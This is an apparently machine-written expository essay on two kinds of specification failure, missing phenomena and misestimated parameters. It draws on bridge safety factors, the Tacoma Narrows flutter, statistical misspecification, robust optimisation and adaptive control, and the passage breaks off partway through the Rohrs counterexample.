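# Missing phenomena and misestimated parameters: two kinds of specification failure

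## Specifications, models and two ways they go wrong

A specification is an explicit statement of what a system should do, or of what could go wrong with it. People who build AI systems depend on specifications because they cannot judge every action a system takes. They use the specification to train, test or defend the system, or to prove properties of it, but a system can fully satisfy its specification and still do harm.

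A specification can fail because of a *misestimated parameter*, which is a quantity with the wrong value. It can also fail because of a *missing phenomenon*, which is a cause, a variable or something people value that affects the outcome but that the specification omits. Designers can guard against a misestimated parameter by allowing for a range of values. This precaution helps with a missing phenomenon only by luck, because there is no value to put a range around.

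### Four forms of specification

A *reward function* assigns a number to a system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards behaviour with higher numbers. The *features* of a reward function are the measured properties it can take into account. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that followed this command literally might break the law, injure pedestrians and even kill its occupants. A reward function for this command would have a single feature, travel time. Researchers call the reward that a system maximises a *proxy reward*, to distinguish it from what people want. A *reward model* is a network that engineers train to score outputs in place of human judges.

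A *formal property* is a statement about a system precise enough for a program to check, and sometimes for a mathematician to prove. Dietterich's talk slides, *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), use the example of a rule that an automated car must keep at least two metres from any pedestrian. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the gap never falls below two metres. The property holds, and the car detects no problem.

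A *threat model* is a list of the ways harm could come about, which designers use to decide what to defend against. According to Dietterich, designers of safety-critical machines usually list the known hazards, set a safety margin around each, and then find the best way to operate within those margins. His example of something new on the road is the Onewheel, a motorised board with one wheel. A hazard list written before people rode Onewheels would not include them, so designers using it would not set a margin around them.

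An *evaluation* is a test used to estimate how a system will behave in use. Dietterich's group trained a program to identify stream insects from photographs, since the mix of species in a stream indicates how polluted it is. The program was right about 90% of the time on test photographs of the 54 insect groups it had learned. Real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, which the program would have assigned to one of those groups because it had no way to answer "none of these".

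Each of these four specifications omits something, but wrong numbers could also make them fail. Two metres may be too short a distance at high speed. The margin around a listed hazard may be too small, or the 90% may be based on too few photographs. A reward that counts comfort and legality may still give them too little weight relative to speed.

### The bridge and the safety factor

The difference between the two errors is easier to see in bridges than in AI systems. Engineers design a bridge using a *model*, a simplified description from which they can calculate whether the bridge will stand. In the simplest model, the bridge stands if its strength exceeds its load, which consists of the deck's weight, the traffic and the steady push of the wind. The strength of the steel is a *parameter*, a quantity in the model whose value somebody has to supply. Weaker steel, heavier lorries and stronger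 winds are different settings of the same few parameters. The *model class* is everything the engineers can describe by changing those settings.

Suppose the steel turns out 20% weaker than the engineers believed, and the load 30% heavier. Engineers have long had a remedy for this, the safety factor. With a factor of 2, as Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains, they calculate the bridge to resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Write $S$ for the estimated strength and $L$ for the estimated load, and let the engineers build so that $S = 2L$. If the real strength is $aS$ and the real load is $bL$, the bridge stands as long as

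$$aS \ge bL, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{b}{a} \le 2.$$

Here $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.3$, which gives 1.625, and the bridge stands. The engineers never needed to know the true values. All the pairs $(a, b)$ that meet the condition form an *uncertainty set*, the range of alternatives the design protects against. A *robust method* chooses actions that do acceptably across a whole uncertainty set, not only for the best estimate. The safety factor is an early example. Hansson notes that the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

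The numbers used to design the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State were good, but the bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. According to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, the design allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour, and the bridge fell in a wind of about 42. The steady force of wind grows with the square of its speed, and $(42/120)^2$ is about 0.12, so the steady force on the bridge that morning was roughly an eighth of what the designers had provided for.

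The federal government appointed three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they found no fault with the steel or the workmanship. They concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind (the conclusions are reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Oscillation destroyed the bridge, and the engineers added that criteria for static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

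The explanation that most engineers now accept is flutter, although they still dispute the details. Wind twists the deck a little. The twisted deck changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushes the deck further in the direction in which it is already moving. The deck springs back past its resting position, and the same thing happens on the other side. A much simplified equation for the angle of twist $\theta$ is

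$$\ddot\theta + 2(\zeta_s - \zeta_w)\,\omega\,\dot\theta + \omega^2\theta = 0,$$

where $\omega$ sets how fast the deck swings, $\zeta_s$ is the damping of the structure, which makes swings die away, and $\zeta_w$ is the contribution of the wind, which feeds them. For a deck of an unfavourable shape $\zeta_w$ rises with the speed of the wind. Below a critical speed the bracket is positive and the twisting fades. Above it the bracket is negative, and every swing is larger than the one before.

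The strength of the steel does not appear in this equation. If the bracket were −0.01, an invented figure, each swing would be about 6.5% larger than the last, and the twist would double in 11 swings. At the 14 swings a minute that observers recorded near the end, doubling would take 47 seconds. Steel twice as strong as ordinary steel is no stiffer, so it could bear twice the twist before it broke. On these figures, a further safety factor of 2 on strength would have kept the bridge up for 47 seconds more.

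No combination of strength, weight and steady wind pressure makes the modelled bridge flutter, so flutter lay outside the model class. An uncertainty set over those quantities could not include it, however wide the designers made the set. After the collapse, engineers added aerodynamics to their calculations. Damping became a parameter, and they could keep a margin on it as they did on strength.

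Safety factors can, however, cover some missing phenomena as well as wrong values. Hansson observes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular way of failing, with one factor for permanent bending, say, and another for fatigue. But he also reports that standard accounts of structural mechanics count "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" among the things that safety factors are meant to compensate for. Both statements are right, because a safety factor can cover an unknown phenomenon if the damage reduces a quantity that has a margin. If nobody thought of rust and it ate away a fifth of the steel, the bridge would lose a fifth of its strength but still stand, because the safety factor provides a margin of strength. Flutter, by contrast, did its damage in a way for which there was no margin.

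Tacoma nearly had one by accident. The original plan, by the state engineer Clark Eldridge, put trusses 25 feet deep under the roadway, but a cheaper design with girders 8 feet deep replaced it. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the state's transport department (WSDOT), reports that leading bridge engineers think Eldridge's bridge would still be standing. Its stiffness would have kept it stable in the winds that destroyed the bridge built instead, whether or not anyone in 1938 was thinking about flutter.

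### Omissions that people know about

Designers leave many things out on purpose. An engineer in a region without earthquakes may omit them to keep the calculation short. This is a *known omission*, meaning the designers know that the phenomenon exists and that the specification lacks it. An *unrecognised omission* is one that nobody involved has thought of.

The designers at Tacoma left out wind-driven oscillation without recognising the danger, although it was already known. WSDOT describes a "blind spot" among the suspension bridge engineers of the 1930s, who blamed earlier collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. John Roebling had deliberately made the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 stable against wind. Four months after Tacoma fell, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that the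 profession had forgotten. The deck at Tacoma heaved so much during construction that the bridge was nicknamed Galloping Gertie, but people who saw it move did not believe it was unsafe. Whether an omission counts as known therefore depends on who writes the specification and how they interpret what they see, not on whether the knowledge exists somewhere.

Designers cannot avoid the problem by including everything in the model, for two reasons that Dietterich gives in his 2017 address. First, nobody can list every condition an action depends on or every consequence it has. A car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but also, in an example famous among AI researchers, a tail pipe with no potato in it. Second, a learned model's error grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to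 estimate its parameters well. Adding missing phenomena can therefore make the other parameter estimates worse.

### Names in other fields

Several fields have arrived at much the same division in different terms. Dietterich's presidential address to the main American association for AI research separates *known unknowns*, the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, from *unknown unknowns*, the aspects that its models do not capture. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in its guidance on estimating the risk of accidents. In economics, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate aversion to *ambiguity* from aversion to *misspecification*. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, defines the two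 by whether the truth is one of the models that the decision maker has posited, as it is under ambiguity but not under misspecification.

These vocabularies do not match exactly. "Misspecification" in the economists' sense excludes a wrong value within the model class, whereas AI researchers often call a reward misspecified when only a weight in it is wrong. Dietterich's "unknown unknowns" are unknown to the machine, so they include known omissions, which its designers know about but never put into the model, as well as unrecognised ones. His 2024 slides distinguish the two. They draw a *modelled universe*, which the system can represent, inside a *known universe*, which the designers know about, inside a *possible universe* with no evident limit. A known omission lies inside the known universe but outside the modelled one, and an unrecognised omission lies outside the known universe.

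Dietterich adds there that with large language models and similar systems, the modelled universe has become nearly identical to the known one, although what these systems have learned may be unreliable. In 2017 he had complained that existing AI systems had "a model of almost nothing". A broader model does not by itself fix a faulty specification. A language model can represent pedestrians, traffic law and the history of bridge failures, but a reward based only on minutes to the airport still omits all of them.

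"Misestimated parameter" and "missing phenomenon" are not established terms in any field. They are plain descriptions, useful because they apply equally to a reward, a proof, a list of threats and a test.

The two errors are worth distinguishing because one has much stronger remedies than the other. In the announcement of a talk on robust AI, Dietterich (2018) promised methods with guarantees for the known unknowns as a group. For the unknown unknowns, he listed three general approaches and mentioned guarantees for one special case, objects from a category the system has never encountered. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have since developed their own safety factors. They train several reward models and trust the most pessimistic, or keep a system unsure of its goal so that it will defer to people. Each technique protects against some set of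 alternatives, and somebody had to decide what that set could contain. Which of these techniques correct only wrong parameter values, and which also protect against phenomena that nobody specified?

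## What separates a wrong value from an absent factor

More measurements can correct a wrong value. If engineers doubt their figure for the strength of steel, they can test more samples, and the average will approach the true strength. But more strength tests would not have taught the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge about flutter, which their model left out. So one way to tell the two errors apart is to collect more data of the same kind and see whether the error shrinks.

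### What more data can do

When statisticians estimate a parameter from $n$ independent observations, the error due to chance usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* calls a model *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and *mis-specified* if no setting does. Enough data will recover the true setting of a well-specified model. A mis-specified model also has an error that more data cannot reduce, because even the best description in the model class differs from the truth.

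The estimate still settles down, but on a wrong answer. Which wrong answer depends on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Write $f$ for the true distribution of the data and $g_\theta$ for the distribution the model gives when its parameter has the value $\theta$. The divergence is

$$D(f \,\|\, g_\theta) = \int f(y)\,\log\frac{f(y)}{g_\theta(y)}\,dy.$$

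It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The logarithm compares an observation's probability in reality with its probability under the model, and the integral averages this comparison over the observations that occur in reality.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a statistician considers only two models, one in which it lands heads 60% of the time and one in which it does so 70% of the time. For a coin, the integral is a sum over heads and tails. The divergence is 0.020 for the 60% model and 0.087 for the 70% model, so the 60% model is nearer the truth. If she starts with no preference between them and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 800 to 1 for the 60% model. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the odds are about 630,000 to 1, and she is almost certain that the fair coin lands heads 60% of the time.

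The odds grow so fast because the divergence sits in an exponent. Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making*, writes Bayes' rule in this form. With the number of observations shown explicitly, it is

$$\text{belief in } \theta \text{ after the data} \;\propto\; \text{belief before} \times e^{-n D(\hat f \,\|\, g_\theta)},$$

where $\hat f$ is the distribution of the data seen so far. As $n$ grows, even a slightly larger divergence becomes ruinous, and almost all belief moves to the nearest member of the class. Berk proved this for Bayesian beliefs in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), and White proved the counterpart for maximum likelihood, the commonest way of fitting a model, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Both results need technical conditions. Neither needs the nearest member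 to be at all near.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study the problem on a machine that turns effort into work. Ideally the work is $\beta x$, where $x$ is the effort and $\beta$ is the rate at which the machine would convert effort if it lost nothing. The true rate is 0.65. Friction and similar losses take a growing share as the effort rises, so the work actually done is

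$$w(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

An analyst who has not thought of friction fits a straight line through the origin and uses its slope to estimate $\beta$. O'Hagan's talk *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) gives results for four amounts of data and three ranges of effort. The standard deviations in brackets are the analyst's stated uncertainty.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
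|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the stated uncertainty falls from 0.029 to 0.012 as the observations increase from 11 to 91, but the estimate hardly changes. The true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations, which might make a careful analyst hesitate, and more than six with 91, which would lead the analyst to regard it as practically impossible. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan call such estimates "biased and over-confident". The left-hand column can also mislead, because 31 observations happened to give almost exactly the right answer and 91 gave a worse one.

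The bottom row follows from the divergence. If measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence at effort $x$ works out as $(w(x) - \beta x)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the nearest line is the one with the smallest average squared gap. Its slope is

$$\beta^* = \frac{\int x\,w(x)\,dx}{\int x^2\,dx},$$

with both integrals taken over the range of the data. For the three ranges this gives 0.605, 0.566 and 0.529, which agrees with O'Hagan's figures to within 0.001. The true rate of 0.65 is the same throughout. What changes is where the analyst looked, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve one has.

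O'Hagan's second example shows how far off a prediction can be. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model treats the cooling as exponential, but the real cooling follows a different curve. Fitted to 91 observations over the first unit of time, the model predicted a maximum temperature of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55, when the true maximum was 12.17. Observations that ran to four units of time, well past the real peak, brought this estimate to 11.85, but the estimate of the object's initial heating rate moved from 10.57 to 12.77, further from the true value of 10.

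New kinds of data can similarly distort estimates. Nuclear TALENT's *Real-world application of discrepancy model*, teaching material for nuclear physicists, describes an attempt to infer the viscosity of the matter formed when heavy nuclei collide. With one kind of measurement, the estimates agreed with the truth. Measurements of how the particles flow then pushed the estimates to the edge of the permitted range, a result labelled "very wrong", unless the analysis allowed for error in the model itself.

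Kennedy and O'Hagan had proposed such an allowance in 2001. It adds an unknown smooth function $\delta(x)$, the *discrepancy*, to the model, so that the work is $\beta x + \delta(x)$ plus measurement error. On the simple machine, the stated uncertainty about $\beta$ becomes much wider and no longer shrinks onto the wrong value, and predictions within the range of the data become good. But O'Hagan reports that the estimate of $\beta$ still misses the true value.

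Any value of the rate $\beta$ fits the data perfectly when paired with a suitable discrepancy $\delta(x)$. At an effort of 1, the machine does about 0.619 units of work. That could mean a rate of 0.65 with 0.031 lost to friction, or a rate of 0.60 with 0.019 gained from some other source. The discrepancy can make up the difference at every other effort too, so even unlimited data would fit both explanations equally well. An engineer rejects the second because friction reduces the work done, and only slightly when the effort is small. O'Hagan advises building that knowledge into $\delta(x)$.

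Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the total error of a computer model into *intrinsic discrepancy*, which comes from simplified physics, and *parametric discrepancy*, which comes from incorrect values. They show that data cannot separate the two unless the analyst fixes the average size of the intrinsic part in advance. For a falling ball, they set it to a positive constant because they know about air resistance. Telling a wrong value from an absent factor therefore requires some knowledge of what is absent, in addition to the data.

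Casfor, Trunschke and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps*, reran the simple machine and found again that more measurements could not make up for a wrong model. Their method corrects the bias, although some error in the stated uncertainty remains. It compares the simple model with an exact one, so it is useful when the exact model exists but takes too long to run. An analyst who doesn't know about friction can't use it, because they have no exact model to compare with.

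### Good predictions from a wrong model

The straight line might be good enough for someone who needed only to predict the machine's output at efforts up to 4. Steinhardt's post explains why this sort of predictive success is poor evidence that a model is correct internally. He is interested in *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that a model infers from observed ones. For example, an AI system might infer people's preferences from their choices. Its designers can check its predictions of the choices much more easily than they can check the inferred preferences.

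He imagines a model that infers how much each customer values each drink from data that do not include the temperature outside. Suppose 80% of customers choose a cold drink on warm days and 30% do on cool days, and half the days are warm. The model would estimate that 55% of customers choose cold drinks, which is correct over a whole season. But it would attribute to customers a mild, steady liking for cold drinks that few of them have on any given day. More sales records would make the 55% estimate more precise without correcting this mistake. A shop that relied on that estimate would run out of cold drinks in a hot month.

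The damage can also be harder to trace. Steinhardt lists several ways fitting can account for variation when the model lacks the relevant variable. It can attribute the variation to something in the data that happens to correlate with temperature, widen the uncertainty about what customers want, or move the inferred values of the drinks closer together so that chance explains more of the choices. He expects a mixture of these in practice. All of them improve the fit to the sales records but distort the inferred preferences.

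Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model with too much freedom fits the noise in too little data. More data reduces overfitting, but Steinhardt's line fitted to a quadratic curve already has ample data and still predicts badly on another part of the curve. He suggests judging an inferred value by whether it predicts well across many situations, including ones that would arise only if somebody intervened. He admits that it is unclear how to train a system to do this, since nobody observes the situations that did not happen.

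One reader replied under Steinhardt's post that a capable learner would not have the problem, because it would try curves other than a straight line and quickly find that a quadratic fits best. This is correct for the line and the quadratic. It is less clear for the drinks, because temperature was not recorded and no curve fitted to the recorded variables can include it. The learner would have to suspect that something was missing, guess what it was and find the weather records, which goes beyond fitting a curve.

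### A parameter fixed at zero

The reader's reply points to a deeper objection, which is that a missing phenomenon is only a parameter that somebody has fixed at zero. Write the simple machine as

$$w(x) = \frac{\beta x}{1 + \kappa x}.$$

The analyst's straight line is this model with $\kappa$ set to 0 instead of its true value, 0.05. In these terms, the error is a wrong number rather than a missing factor, and if the analyst estimates $\kappa$ along with $\beta$, more data will correct both. Flutter can be described the same way, since the designers at Tacoma in effect set the wind's contribution to damping at zero. Someone with a large enough model can describe any absent factor as a wrong value.

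Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in the US nuclear regulator's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* that when changing a parameter's value amounts to subtly changing the model's form, one can argue that "no precise distinction exists between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty". They add that the guidance still treats the two differently.

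The objection is mathematically sound, and it shows that no factor is missing in an absolute sense. But a method works with one particular model, in which it varies some quantities and holds the rest fixed. A method that varies only $\beta$ cannot account for friction, because an uncertainty set around $\beta$ contains only straight lines, however wide it is. If the method also varies friction, then friction is an ordinary parameter. Whether an error is a wrong value or an absent factor therefore depends on what the method lets vary.

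If this reply is right, a quantity that the model includes at a wrong value should do the same sort of damage as one it omits. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (Varner, 2026) happens to provide a test. Varner's software collects an ensemble of parameter sets that fit the data about equally well, rather than a single best set, and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. He tried it on a standard model of blood clotting with 34 chemical species and 42 rate constants. The software estimated ten of the constants and kept the other 32 at their published values.

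Varner generated artificial data from the model, added noise, and fitted the ten free constants to curves of thrombin, an enzyme that drives clotting. He then predicted the curves for starting conditions he had held back. With the correct model, the 95% intervals covered the true curve at 87–90% of time points, averaged over five repetitions. In another version, he shifted six of the 32 fixed constants by 30% before generating the data, then fitted the model with the published values. No setting of the ten free constants could reproduce the true curves, and the 95% intervals covered them at only 31–48% of time points.

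The model's equations included every substance and reaction in the artificial blood, and the only fault was in six numbers. Yet the intervals failed much as they would have if Varner had left out a reaction, because the software varied only the ten constants it was allowed to change. Varner himself concludes that uncertainty about parameters cannot account for error in the rest of the model. The comparison is rough, because his intervals are not strict probability statements and their coverage fell short of 95% even when the model was right. Still, those limitations don't easily explain a drop in coverage from nearly nine points in ten to fewer than half.

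With the wrong constants, the predicted peaks were still within 4–6% of the true values, compared with 6–7% in his main run with the correct model, so they did little to reveal the error. The free constants had shifted to compensate for the wrong fixed ones, which is another form of the problem Steinhardt warned about. Even with the correct model, one estimated constant was wrong by a factor of five, but the predictions stayed accurate because errors in some constants cancelled errors in others.

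Varner's result also limits what the more-data test can establish. An error that survives unlimited data lies outside what the method can vary, but the test does not show whether the cause is absent from the model or merely held fixed. The two require different repairs. Varner's model lists 42 constants, and anyone can let more of them vary, though this requires a larger search and more data to estimate them. The analyst who drew a straight line has no friction term to free and would have to add one to the model.

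A method cannot let everything vary, because there is no complete list of what could vary. Mukhopadhyay describes the search for unknown values within a known form as finite, with several established theories to guide it, and the search for the form itself as infinite, with no established general theory. The discrepancy function $\delta(x)$ is an attempt to let the form vary. On the simple machine, it gave good predictions inside the range of the data but did not recover $\beta$.

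### Three cases, and when an omission is harmless

A method protects against a specification error when the truth lies inside its uncertainty set, as the safety factor protected the bridge with weak steel.

The truth can also lie outside the set because of a known omission. The designers can then add the missing factor to the model, or bound its effect without modelling it. If engineers know that friction never takes more than 30% of the work at the efforts they plan to use, the output lies between $0.7\beta x$ and $\beta x$, whatever the shape of the loss. A constant held at a doubtful value, like Varner's six, can be treated as a known omission for practical purposes, since somebody can identify it.

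None of this is possible when the omission is unrecognised. Drouin and colleagues restrict bounding calculations to omissions that analysts know about, and leave unknown ones to other measures, such as safety margins. More data of the same kind will only make analysts more confident in the nearest wrong model.

Many omissions are harmless, including some that nobody has noticed. An omission is harmless when the decision would still be acceptable with the factor included. The factor may be too weak to matter, as friction is at an effort of 0.1, where it takes only 0.5% of the work. It may affect only a quantity that already has a margin, as when rust reduces a bridge's spare strength. Or it may stay the same as when the data were collected, so that the fitted values absorb it. O'Hagan uses the term *tuning parameter* for a parameter that people adjust only to make the model fit, without caring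 about its true value. A slope of 0.565 is good enough for them, and its predictions are off by less than 0.1 units of work at efforts up to 4.

That last kind of harmlessness is easily lost, because people often build models to change something. Suppose the owner of the machine wants more output and, using the straight line as a guide, raises the effort to 20. The line predicts 11.3 units of work, but the machine produces only 6.5.

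## How robust methods absorb error, and where they stop

Suppose the owner of the simple machine plans more cautiously. He allows for any rate $\beta$ between 0.50 and 0.65, and promises a customer only what the machine would deliver at the lowest rate. At an effort of 4 he promises 2.0 units and the machine delivers 2.17, so he keeps his promise even though he never considered friction. At an effort of 20 he promises 10 units, but the machine delivers only 6.5.

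No straight line describes friction, but at an effort of 4, friction reduces the output no more than a slightly lower rate would. At an effort of 20, it has the same effect as lowering the rate to 0.325, which is outside his range. If he extended the range down to 0.30, he could deliver what he promised at 20. But at 4 he would promise little more than half of what the machine can do, and at 40 he would promise 12 units and deliver 8.7.

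### The worst case and the average

The owner's method is the oldest robust design. Write $a$ for an action, $\theta$ for the unknown parameter, $\Theta$ for the range of values to guard against and $u(a,\theta)$ for how good the result is. The decision maker solves

$$\max_a \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; u(a,\theta).$$

For each action, she finds the parameter value that gives the worst result, then picks the action whose worst result is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this *max-min* rule its standard axiomatic justification in 1989. But Obłój and Wiesel (2021) point out in *Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing* that the rule adds a subjective input, the set of parameter values to consider, and that the axioms give little guidance on choosing it. If the set included every possible rate down to zero, the owner would promise nothing and so be completely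 protected.

*Bayesian averaging* replaces the worst case with a weighted average. The decision maker lists several models, gives each a prior probability, and updates it on the data $y$:

$$P(M \mid y) \;\propto\; P(M) \int P(y \mid \theta, M)\, P(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta.$$

The integral measures how well model $M$ predicted the data, averaged over her beliefs about its parameters. She then takes the action with the best average result across the models. If the owner lists both the straight line and the curve with friction, enough data will move nearly all his belief to the curve. Until then, averaging gives him little protection. With 90% of his belief on the line and 10% on the curve, he expects 10.8 units at an effort of 20, still 4.3 more than he will get.

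If he never lists the curve, its prior $P(M)$ is effectively zero, and no data can raise its probability. Even for the models on the list, Obłój and Wiesel think the method is often too elaborate to use in practice, because someone has to state beliefs about the models and each model's parameters, and then compute the result.

### A ball of probability distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* does not need a list of parameters. The decision maker starts from one base model $P_0$, a probability distribution over outcomes $X$, and guards against every distribution within a distance $\delta$ of it:

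$$\max_a \; \min_{P:\; d(P, P_0) \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(a, X)\big].$$

These distributions form a ball around the base model. They need not share its formula, so the ball can contain distributions that no setting of the base model's parameters would produce. The choice of distance measure determines which distributions the ball can contain.

One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(P \,\|\, P_0)$. Suppose the base model gives a failure probability $q$. Another distribution in the ball can give it probability $p$ only if

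$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \delta.$$

Solving this for a radius of 0.01 gives the highest failure probability that the method guards against:

| Probability in the base model | Highest probability in the ball |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 0.16% |
| Zero | Zero |

The ball protects well against rare failures. It includes distributions in which a failure estimated at 0.1% is eight times as likely, and one estimated at one in a million is about 1,600 times as likely. But a failure estimated at zero has zero probability in every distribution in the ball. As $q$ approaches zero with $p$ fixed, the first term of the condition grows without limit, so no finite radius can include the failure.

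This matters a great deal when the base model is a record of past data. In a record of a thousand car journeys, anything that happened on none of them has probability zero, and a Kullback-Leibler ball around the record contains only different weightings of those journeys. This limit depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. With $D(P_0 \,\|\, P)$ in place of $D(P \,\|\, P_0)$, a radius of 0.01 would admit a new outcome with a probability of up to about 1%.

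*Wasserstein* distance also allows new outcomes. It treats a distribution as a pile of probability and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Suppose a model puts the load on a bridge at exactly 50 tonnes, and the bridge would fail at 100. Moving 1% of the probability from 50 to 100 takes $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ tonnes of work. So a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.5 tonnes includes a distribution with a 1% chance of collapse, even though collapse has zero probability under the base model. A Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius around the same model would contain only the model itself.

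But the new outcomes are still loads. To calculate the work, the designer must place every outcome on a scale, and a twisting deck cannot be placed on a scale of tonnes. Obłój and Wiesel, who use Wasserstein balls to study investment, also begin by fixing the space of possible outcomes, which are changes in the prices of a given list of assets. Their investor can use this method to guard against a price fall that the base model rules out, but not against a broker who fails to hand over the shares, because that is not a price change.

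### Allowing for the chance that no model is right

A decision maker may have several carefully reasoned models and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a criterion for her. They call her reasoned models *structured* and write $Q$ for the set of them. All other probability distributions over the same states are *unstructured*: nobody has a theory behind them, and they stand in for the ways the structured models could be wrong. In its most tractable version, the criterion gives an action $f$ the value

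$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q}\; \min_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, q) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum searches for the distribution $p$ that makes the action look worst, but with a penalty that grows as $p$ moves away from the structured model $q$. The outer minimum takes the lowest of the resulting values across all structured models. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\lambda$ expresses a strong fear that the models are wrong. With an infinite $\lambda$, the decision maker considers only the structured models, and the criterion reduces to max-min over $Q$.

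Suppose a failure costs 100 and anything else costs nothing, and the chance of failure is 0.1% under one structured model and 0.3% under another. Max-min over the two gives a value of −0.30. For each model $q$, the inner minimum is $-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_q[e^{-u/\lambda}]$, and with $\lambda = 50$ the lower of the two values is −0.95. Under the minimizing distribution, the chance of failure is 2.2%, about seven times the 0.3% in the worse model. The decision maker would therefore pay about three times as much to avoid the risk as she would if she worried only about which of her models was right.

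If both models put the chance of failure at zero, the value is zero for every $\lambda$, even if failure would cost a million. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define their general criterion for a wide family of distances, but this version, like every other based on what they call a *divergence*, attaches an infinite penalty to an event that the structured model rules out. Changing the distance would remove that restriction, but the decision maker would still have to list the states of the world first, because their framework defines an action as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. She can doubt every probability she has assigned, but a state she has not imagined has no probability or consequence assigned to it. She also has to supply the utility $u$ and the number $\lambda$.

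Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) build on this criterion in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*. They study a researcher who wants to estimate some quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, from a model she does not fully trust. They assume that the quantity still has a true value when the model is wrong. This assumption holds in a trial that recruited too many friends of the early participants. If treating one person also affects others, the meaning of "the effect of the treatment" is less clear, and the researcher has to choose a definition before the method can protect her.

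They also find that worrying about misspecification may not by itself change the estimate. If a researcher can say nothing about how her model might be wrong, her best choice in large samples, under squared error loss, is maximum likelihood, the method she would have used if she had trusted the model. To do better, she needs to know something about the misspecification, in the form of sufficiently informative constraints on certain averages of the data.

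### The Rohrs counterexample

Control engineers met these limits with *adaptive controllers*, which adjust their own settings as they run to suit the system they steer, called the *plant*. The designer doesn't need to know the plant's parameters, because the controller compensates for them by trial. But according to Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, instability in an adaptive controller contributed to the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes in the 1960s.

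By the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would remain stable whatever the plant's parameters were. They assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the control input appears in the equation. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when this assumption is false. They considered it false for every physical system, because real machines always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out.

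Their example has an output $y$, a control input $u$ and a command $r$. In the notation of control theory, where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time, the plant and the behaviour the designer wants from it are

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u, \qquad y_m = \frac{3}{s+3}\,r.$$

The factor $2/(s+1)$ is the plant as the designer models it, which obeys $\dot y = -y + 2u$. The other factor is a lag between the control signal and its effect, and it settles about 15 times as quickly as the rest of the plant. The designer leaves this lag out. The second equation is the *reference model*, whose output $y_m$ the plant should imitate.

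The controller applies $u = k_y y + k_r r$ and adjusts its two settings, or *gains*, according to the error $e = y_m - y$:

$$\dot k_y = y\,e, \qquad \dot k_r = r\,e.$$

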